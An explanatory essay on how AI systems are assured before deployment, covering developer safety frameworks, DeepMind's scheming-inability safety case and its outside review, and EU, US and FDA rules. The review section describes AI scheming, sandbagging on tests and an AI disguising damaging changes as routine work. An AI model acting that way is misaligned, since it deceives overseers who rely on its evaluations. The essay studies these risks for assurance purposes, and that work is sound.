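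Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests that indirectly measure these abilities, and may also have human experts attack the model or outside organisations test it. It treats the results of any one round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may find better ways to draw them out. OpenAI does not deploy the model if the risk remaining after safeguards is too high. If the risk is acceptable, it records why, and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification.

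This has several features of a safety case, but it covers only a narrow class of harms. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes cases where a model contributes to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. A lethal methotrexate order kills one patient, so even if 1,000 hospitals had ten such deaths a year in total, each would be a separate incident. None of the four categories covers the accidental misreading of a note.

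Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also covers only catastrophic risks. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it describes how its models could cause a catastrophe, what its tests found, which safeguards it uses, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision.

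Two of the frameworks METR examined come closer to addressing everyday uses. Cohere's covers insecure code and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination, and NVIDIA's bases the risk category partly on a model's intended use and level of autonomy. These examples suggest that developers can include some ordinary harms in a framework without analysing every customer's business.

### Criticism from safety engineers

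In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby found that the company and government frameworks they examined did not mention hazard analysis, explicit safety requirements, guards or defence in depth. The frameworks relied on weak tests such as red-teaming, and developers responded to problems by adjusting the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compared to a fox guarding the henhouse. They also thought that developers focused too much on malicious users of future systems, since imperfect AI could do serious damage without malice, for example by doing people's jobs badly.

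The complaint about defence in depth is now the most outdated. By October 2024, Anthropic had published a plan for four layers of protection against misuse. It would control who gets access, screen requests and answers in real time, review the answers again afterwards, and respond quickly when someone got past the other layers. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises safeguards at least as strong as those it eventually built, which include access controls and rewards for people who report weaknesses.

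However, learned models do most of the screening, and engineers can't check a classifier for dangerous chemistry questions as thoroughly as they can check a simple guard. The layers probably make misuse much harder, but Anthropic says it can't guarantee that they will work against attackers who keep adapting.

Developers have also begun to do a form of hazard analysis. OpenAI and Anthropic write threat models, which describe how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and use them to choose tests. This is narrower than hazard analysis in aviation because the developers start from a short list of catastrophes. An engineer who started from a hospital's work would find hazards that those lists omit, such as a missing order to stop a blood thinner.

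Anthropic's policy now also takes some account of the setting in which a model is used. One of its thresholds applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and Anthropic expects it may later cover systems in government and other high-stakes settings. But this threshold is meant to address sabotage that makes a global catastrophe more likely, so Bloomfield and Rushby's criticism still holds for ordinary errors in critical work.

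Developers can reasonably reply that a general model has no single use to analyse. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this but answer that other industries also face endless possibilities. Nuclear engineers can't list every wave that might hit a power station, so they design for the largest credible tsunami. AI developers seem to have chosen their worst cases in a similar way, but they have not explained why they chose those cases.

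The reply is also weaker once a model has been on sale for a while. OpenAI lists market analyses and monitoring of released models among its sources for assessing risk. From these, a developer can learn that many customers use its model in hospitals, and could analyse a few of those uses in detail, though it still couldn't analyse the layout of a particular clinic's order screen.

### Building a safety case for a frontier model

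Several developers and the UK's AI Security Institute have adopted the safety case as a way to justify releasing frontier models, the most capable general models. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. A safety case writer makes a claim about the system, divides it into smaller claims, and connects each of these to evidence by an argument. For an aircraft, the smaller claims might concern individual components. Nobody can divide a language model into components with known functions, so writers usually make claims about what the model can or can't do.

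Google DeepMind published a case of this kind in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argues that the model is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Let *H* mean that the model can cause such harm, *S* that it can hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans, and *A* that it has basic situational awareness, or knowledge of what it is and where it is running. The argument is then:

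*H* requires both *S* and *A*.
The model lacks *S* or lacks *A*.
Therefore, not *H*.

The argument is valid, so its conclusion is as strong as its two premises. DeepMind supports the first premise with published research and its own reasoning about threats, and the second with tests of the model on tasks that require stealth or situational awareness.

With an inability argument, DeepMind does not have to prove that the model's goals are good, which nobody knows how to do. But the argument holds only until models understand their situation, and developers are working to give them that understanding because it makes them more useful.

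Many other arguments for AI are comparative, such as the argument that a tool is no worse than the people or software it replaces. Lee, Zhu and colleagues note that nobody may ever have formally certified what the tool replaces. To argue that its order tool was no worse than doctors typing orders themselves, the hospital would first have to measure how often the doctors' orders were wrong.

### The review of DeepMind's case

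Six outside reviewers, including Bloomfield, each spent about a day a week for three months examining DeepMind's safety case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues praise the safety case as unusually explicit about its structure and weak points. But they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide whether to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it only as research.

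The review judged the safety case by the standard of a deployment decision. If the case was a research exercise, some of its gaps are forgivable, but then DeepMind based the release on other evidence that the review did not assess.

DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the case, so the reviewers set their own threshold of 100 to 1,000 deaths, thousands of casualties, or losses above $1 billion from one incident. DeepMind also did not specify whether "the model" includes the tools, memory and safeguards around it. The case covers "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. The reviewers found no published hazard analysis or derivation of safety requirements, though DeepMind may have these internally.

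Barrett and colleagues also disputed the first premise. DeepMind reasons that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from causing severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers replied that people have caused enormous damage by accident, without hiding anything. Besides the CrowdStrike update, they cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which installed faulty code in 2012. The code sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

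Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, but CrowdStrike's update cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. These incidents count against the premise even though both were accidents and DeepMind's case concerns deliberate scheming, because an AI that wanted to cause such damage could make the same kind of change openly and let people mistake it for routine work.

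On the second premise, the reviewers judged that the tests moderately support the claim that the model performs poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the ability in real use. The model might do better with better tools or more accumulated information. DeepMind also had no proof that the model wasn't sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on the tests).

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield helped develop, and some of their complaints are about departures from its notation. Those matter less than the missing definitions, which would be a problem under any method. The reviewers also had little contact with DeepMind, though it clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft. They describe the gaps as typical of the field.

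The work took about four person-months, which is little effort compared with training a frontier model but slow compared with release schedules. Anthropic gives outside reviewers of its Risk Reports 30 days to comment, so matching that scrutiny would take about four people working full time. The reviewers receive the report after the chief executive has approved it, at about the time it goes to the board. They can only publish their objections and have no equivalent of an aviation regulator's power to keep an aircraft out of service.

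### Safety cases that begin too late

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, compare research on safety cases for frontier AI with established practice and find that it uses the name and much of the notation but omits a good deal of the method. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers begin the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. Frontier safety cases mostly begin when the model is finished and focus on whether to release it.

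Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence. If developers begin a safety case after training, they can record that the model failed to show a dangerous ability, but it is too late to choose training data that might have prevented the ability from developing.

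They also question how developers define hazards. Training a model towards a badly chosen goal is a well-known hazard, but some frontier safety cases count only harm on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths. An engineer would record any hazard that could hurt someone, and then assess its severity. By leaving out smaller harms, developers may also miss early signs of larger ones.

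Feakins and colleagues sketch an example of a fuller case for two hazards, a model that deceives its developers and a model that helps to make weapons of mass destruction. For each, they set out controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. For the weapons hazard, the developer would first accept that it can't remove every relevant fact from the training data. It would then train the model to refuse dangerous requests, train it further to reason about safety rules, and name a person to accept the remaining risk.

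The sketch shows where the evidence should go, but not how much would be enough. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reduced the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. On the scale of IEC 61508, a tenfold reduction is the minimum for the lowest safety integrity level, and the model may behave differently outside the tests in which this reduction was measured.

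Some AI researchers doubt that safety cases are worth having. According to Feakins and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt argues that they damage people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Safety engineers similarly worry about "paper safety", where a company writes a safety case to confirm a decision it has already made. Even if DeepMind's case never influenced a release, it let outsiders identify the premise they disagreed with.

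### Who analyses the hazards of a particular use

Bloomfield and Rushby leave the hazard analysis of a particular use to the people who build the application. In practice, that could be the vendor of the drug-order tool, the hospital, or nobody. The developers' frameworks hardly cover such uses, so they don't make clear who does the analysis. Neither do the surveys of US hospitals, which covered whether hospitals had tested predictive models for accuracy and bias. A hospital can do both without considering what happens when the record system goes down.

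A deployer that wants to do the analysis properly will struggle to keep it up to date. The IET recommends strict control of every version of the software, data and outside code in a safety-related system. But Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out that the supplier of a language model may change it without the deployer's agreement or even notice. After such a change, the hospital's safety case would cover a model it no longer uses.

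Lee, Zhu and colleagues worked through a safety case for an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders, which suggests that deployers can write safety cases for such uses. Because this was a demonstration by researchers, it doesn't show how many agencies would do the work on their own. A hospital could begin by requiring in its contract that the vendor supply its hazard analysis, name the model version, and give notice of changes. The hospital would then find out before using the tool if the vendor has no hazard analysis.

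### Holding back a model voluntarily

Developers sometimes act on their own rules. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It had concluded this only the night before. OpenAI tightened security around the model, began monitoring its reasoning whenever it worked as an agent, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

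OpenAI paused some work without waiting for proof of danger, as a safety engineer would want a developer to do when a result is uncertain. It also had a framework to follow, first published in December 2023, well before models came close to this level of capability. But work could continue if it met the new security requirements, which OpenAI set itself.

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a better example of a staged release, because it limited who could use the model. If testers missed a fault, fewer people can suffer from it or exploit it, and the developer can learn from real use before deciding whether to widen access. This resembles the limited trial that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend, except that Anthropic set the limit itself.

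Both companies acted voluntarily. Anthropic issued five versions of its scaling policy between February and July 2026. Some changes strengthened the policy, for instance by letting the trust that oversees the company request an outside review, but developers can also loosen rules they set themselves. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that honesty about such limits is on balance better than keeping commitments a company won't follow in practice.

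These examples are also a poor guide to ordinary critical applications. A model that can break into power stations threatens the public at large, and its developer would expect governments to notice. A vendor whose tool occasionally gets a drug dose wrong faces much less attention and has no published threshold at which it would stop deployment.

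## What laws and regulators require before deployment

A vendor that sets no safety threshold of its own may still have to meet legal requirements. Governments can require approval before a product goes into use, let its maker certify it, or leave the courts to deal with any harm afterwards. Most countries combine these approaches.

### Approval, self-certification and liability

Under an approval system, such as the FAA's certification of airliners, a product stays off the market until a regulator or outside assessor accepts the evidence for it. Approval removes much of the reward for skipping tests, because a firm can't gain a head start with a product that hasn't passed. Firms may still race to apply first, and each has a reason to submit the least evidence the regulator will accept.

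Under self-certification, the manufacturer checks its own product against the rules and declares that it complies, as US carmakers do. It can release the product as soon as it is willing to sign the declaration. The manufacturer still faces pressure to release early, and the main restraint is the chance that a regulator will discover a false declaration and punish the company.

Liability law requires no check before release but makes firms pay for harm. A firm that expects to pay for its share of the harm will test voluntarily. The lawsuits over the TruDi surgical navigation system show why a firm might expect to pay less. One patient had surgery in June 2022, and her case was still open in February 2026, when Tuoi Tre News carried Reuters' investigation. If only one in four injured patients wins, a vendor expects to pay for a quarter of the harm. But liability covers dangers that no regulator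 thought of, and it doesn't delay safe products.

### What the EU's AI Act demands

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, combines approval with self-certification. Its main pre-release duties apply to two groups of "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and decisions about welfare benefits. Annex I covers products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The drug-order tool would be in the second group if it counted as a medical device that needs outside assessment.

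*Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to manage risk. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must remove or reduce them through design where it can, add protective measures for the rest, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before release, it must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. Other articles cover training data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security.

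This is close to what safety engineers do, but the Act doesn't specify how low the risk must be. One vendor could set its limit at one harmful draft in 100 and another at one in 10,000. An authority could object that the first limit doesn't suit the tool's purpose, but probably only after the tool was on sale. The duty also covers only risks that the vendor can reasonably reduce through design or information. The vendor has little control over whether a clinic gives doctors time to read the drafts.

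*Article 43* of the EU AI Act (European Commission) determines who checks that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements before deployment. The table combines its rules with the dates in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act. A notified body is an independent assessor that a government has authorised.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Date now in force | Who checks before release |
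|---|---|---|---|
| Most Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | The provider |
| Biometrics, also in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | The provider, if it fully applies official standards; otherwise a notified body |
| Products in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, often a notified body |

Most systems listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act need no outside approval. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the self-assessment procedure, in which the provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its technical documents, and checks that its development process matches them. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to more of these uses, but it must consider whether there are enough qualified assessors.

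The amendments also give providers some say in whether an AI component counts as high-risk. A component has a "safety function" if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes components meant only for efficiency or convenience. This spares providers much paperwork for harmless features. But a component can be dangerous even if its purpose isn't safety, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed the risk of not classifying such a component as safety-critical.

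### The case for and against the delay

The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, a notice from the law firm Garrigues. Without them, many of the high-risk duties would have applied six days later.

The European Parliament and Council say the delay was needed because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the Act were not ready on time. Without standards, companies would have had to guess what counts as compliance, and the cost would have been higher than legislators had expected.

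*Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* (Semedo, Valpaços and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 studies, 62 of which described problems with the regulatory framework. No harmonised EU standards existed for AI medical devices, and the AI Act and the medical device rules take different approaches to managing risk and monitoring products after release. Some companies were using American guidance to work through the European process. The review counts the problems researchers described, but doesn't measure how long the rules delayed any product.

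Opponents of the Commission's proposals are concerned about the people the rules were meant to protect. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a financial regulation campaign group, told Euronews (2025) that under the proposals a biased model could deny someone a loan without their knowledge. Discrimination and data protection laws still apply, but they mostly help people who already suspect something went wrong.

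The lack of standards is a better reason to postpone certification than to postpone testing. A vendor doesn't need an official standard to list the ways its tool could hurt someone, or to test it on realistic cases. Legislators could have kept the original date for those duties and delayed only the formal proof of compliance.

The treatment of older systems is harder to defend. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new deadline, it can generally keep selling that system without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A company with credit-scoring software that is nearly ready in November 2027 therefore has a reason to release it that month and to avoid major improvements afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Some protection for existing products is reasonable, because a sudden ban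 could remove systems that work well, but a similar deadline for systems sold to private users would have weakened the incentive to rush.

### Rules for US government agencies

The United States has no comparable federal law for private companies, but it has rules for the government's own AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, set out the current rules in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems.

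An AI use is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system in a way that reflects real use before deploying it. If the agency can't inspect a commercial model, it can send the model test cases or give the vendor data to run. The agency must also write an assessment of the system's purpose, data quality, and possible effects on the public. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk.

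Agencies must then monitor the system, train its operators, and give people a way to appeal where appropriate. They had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, but the memorandum doesn't define "limited".

The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement after finding, based on a written risk assessment, that compliance would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and review it every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary. These conditions are much stricter than those for the military's Barrier Removal Board. But Vought also wants the officer to "champion their agency's AI goals", so the same person is responsible for promoting AI and deciding on exemptions.

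### What audits of the agencies found

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses among more than 3,600 that agencies reported for 2025. More than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. An agency may have run a test without recording it, and agencies still had until the April deadline to fill the gaps.

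Many federal agencies did not complete the required entries for their high-impact AI uses. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had completed the entries for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. NASA had not finished the independent review of its only high-impact use. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update. Homeland Security uses an app that identifies people from photographs during law enforcement operations, so a wrong match could lead officers to detain the wrong person.

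Agencies can also avoid the requirements by reclassifying a system. Brookings identified 32 uses that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024 but no longer classed as high-impact in 2025. Nine were Justice Department uses in law enforcement. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency said the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. Eight uses moved the other way. Some downgrades may be correct, such as the Environmental Protection Agency's reclassification of a records management system. But FedScoop found hardly any formal waivers, perhaps because reclassifying a system is easier.

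The clearest example comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for veterans. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the department's inspector general, examined two general chatbots that staff could use with patient information. Staff often used them to draft clinical notes and summarise care. The department had classed an AI scribe that does similar work as high-impact, which required testing before deployment. It had not classed the chatbots as high-impact. Its leaders compared them to search engines, and the department stressed that users were responsible for the output.

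The department could therefore tell FedScoop that it had complied, although the rules had never applied to two tools its clinicians were using. It also had no way to tell which notes staff had written with AI, so investigators could not trace a harmful error back to a chatbot. The inspector general did not report any harm to patients. The department agreed to evaluate whether the chatbots are high-impact and has begun changing its system for reporting safety problems.

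The drug-order tool could escape the requirements in the same way, because a hospital manager could argue that the doctor's decision is the principal basis for each order and that the AI only types it up. Vought specifies that a use can be high-impact even if a person oversees it, but the agency makes the first judgement. Congress's auditors can find such failures years later. According to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*, they found that the Small Business Administration had published no AI inventory from 2021 through 2024, although the law required one.

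### Medical devices that change after clearance

When the FDA clears a device, it examines one version. A manufacturer that later changes the device needs a new clearance if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer is the first to judge whether it could. If the manufacturer had to apply again every time it retrained an AI model, it might leave known errors in place to avoid the paperwork.

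In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* together with a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what risks they could bring. It can then release updates that follow the plan without submitting a new application. For example, the maker of a program that finds strokes on brain scans could plan to retrain it for new scanners, and promise to release only versions that miss no more strokes than the original on a fixed test.

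The EU has a similar rule for systems that keep learning after release. They don't need a new assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented at the first one.

Such plans let the regulator focus on the method for checking updates instead of each update, which suits software that changes every few months. The protection depends on the quality of the test. If engineers use the same 2,000 scans after every update, they may gradually tune the program to those scans, so the plan should require new ones. A plan also can't cover a change that the manufacturer doesn't control, such as an unannounced update to another company's language model.

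The FDA also needs staff who can judge whether a plan is good. It lost AI scientists from its imaging and software unit and about a third of a roughly 30-person group that wrote policy on digital devices, according to Tuoi Tre News. The scientists in the imaging unit had tried to "break" manufacturers' models in a range of clinical situations. Two former employees said the workload had since nearly doubled for some reviewers.

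Andrew Nixon, a spokesperson for the US health department, replied that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product and is still recruiting specialists. That may be true of the written standards, but doubling a reviewer's applications halves the time available to find flaws in each one.

### Self-driving vehicles

US carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can test cars after they go on sale, investigate defects and order recalls. The standards cover parts such as brakes and seat belts but set no minimum for how well software must drive. A company can therefore put a driverless car with ordinary controls on the road without federal approval of its driving, although some states, including California, require a permit.

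In the EU, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. A 2022 regulation applies this requirement to fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer must explain its safety design and show that it has a system for managing safety. The authority or its technical experts then check the evidence and run tests. The regulation initially allowed approval only for small production runs, so it also worked as a limited trial.

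Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a separate authorisation for self-driving vehicles. The government must write safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a standard that is higher than the average human driver and harder to measure. A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and it commits a crime if it withholds important safety information. That offence is aimed at the kind of silence that followed the Cruise accident. The government planned to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027.

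The American approach let Waymo build up the mileage that now supports its record on injuries. It also let Uber test with one distracted employee in each car and no formal safety plan. Under an approval scheme like the EU's or Britain's, an assessor would probably have asked about the staffing and the safety plan before the first public trip. Neither the EU nor Britain requires a company to prove a low death rate by driving hundreds of millions of miles first, so a service like Waymo's is still possible there. But the company must persuade the authority before it starts, and a cautious authority could take years to agree.

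### Approval in stages

An intermediate approach is to approve a product for a few users and relax supervision as evidence builds up. For example, a state could let an AI system prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Doctors would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the system's decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

The state could also restrict the system to a short list of topical treatments, so that the AI couldn't order methotrexate however badly it misread a patient's answers.

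If doctors found no harmful errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 3% by the rule of three. If they still had found none after 500, the limit would be 0.6%. These figures assume that doctors notice every error. If they notice only six in ten, the limit after 500 prescriptions would be about 1%.

Those numbers are enough to find a system that often prescribes badly, but not one that rarely fails. Suppose the AI overlooks an important reason not to use a treatment, such as pregnancy, in one patient in 1,000. There is a 90% chance that no such case appears among the first 100 patients and a 61% chance that none appears among the first 500. If doctors then checked 20 prescriptions a week, they would take almost a year, on average, to find one.

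In the first stage, a doctor can stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it, but for the next 400 patients, the review may come after treatment has begun. A later review is easier to justify for acne creams than for most drugs, because the most common harm is probably irritated skin and patients can stop using the cream. For drugs that can kill, these patient numbers would be far too small.

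A regulator could strengthen the scheme with little added burden. It could specify how many errors would send the company back to the previous stage, and restart the count after a major update. It could also send reviewers invented cases of patients who should not get the treatment, to measure how many mistakes they catch.

### Whether approval slows useful products

Critics of prior approval argue that it protects established companies. If approval costs $2 million, a vendor with 1,000 hospital customers pays $2,000 per hospital, while a start-up with 20 pays $100,000 per hospital. The start-up may give up even if its product is better. Approval also delays safe products, and officials who fear blame for a harmful product have a reason to ask for too much evidence.

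The EU has tried to reduce the burden on small companies by giving them a simpler way to meet the rules on quality management and by offering them priority access to some regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop and test products under an authority's supervision. Semedo and colleagues report that it was still unclear how the sandboxes would work, so their benefit is uncertain.

The main argument for requiring approval before deployment is that many organisations skip checks they aren't required to do. About a third of the US hospitals that used predictive AI skipped checks on most of their models, even though the checks were often cheap and the hospitals had good reason to want models that worked.

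Making checks compulsory isn't enough. OMB's rules were mandatory, but each federal agency decided whether they applied, did its own assessment and reported on itself. Approval can also be weak in practice. The FDA's 510(k) route lets most AI devices onto the market without a new trial on patients, and the FAA relied partly on Boeing's own employees to check the 737 MAX. An approval system that accepts weak evidence can delay products and still give buyers more confidence than the evidence justifies.

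The balance therefore depends on the product. Approval is easier to justify when an error could kill, when the people at risk did not choose the technology, or when buyers can't judge the evidence themselves. Staged authorisation makes more sense when early errors are mild and reversible. In both cases, a regulator can limit the harm from delay by publishing what evidence it wants and setting itself a deadline.

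### Staff, access and the power to refuse

Regulators need enough skilled staff to examine the evidence. The FDA authorised roughly 680 AI devices from 2023 through 2025, about 225 a year. If the 25 or so scientists left in its imaging and software unit shared that work equally, each device would get about six weeks of one person's time, compared with nine weeks when the unit had 40 scientists. This estimate is rough because other FDA staff also review devices and the unit has other duties. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took about four months of one person's time and covered only one kind of risk.

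Hiring more specialists is difficult because AI companies pay more. Brookings found in April 2026 that the US government had advertised only 160 full-time jobs explicitly requiring AI expertise since the start of 2025. Regulators can partly make up for this by using outside experts. The EU's AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models and some of the products built on them, may appoint independent specialists and auditors.

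Regulators also need access to the product and the company's evidence. The AI Office can order companies to give it access to their systems, explain how those systems work and preserve relevant records. For the drug-order tool, an authority would want to run its own notes through the exact version on sale, see every test result, including unfavorable ones, and learn of updates before hospitals receive them. But the AI Office's powers over finished products mostly cover those whose maker also developed the underlying model. If a vendor builds its tool on another company's model, a national authority usually has to supervise the tool and may have far fewer specialists.

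Finally, someone outside the company or agency needs the power to refuse deployment. The AI Office can fine companies that break the rules, order corrections, and impose further penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day they fail to comply. These powers could deter careless releases, but the office would often use them only after a product reached users. For products that could kill, the regulator should be able to withhold permission until the evidence is good enough, and to withdraw permission when an update makes that evidence outdated.
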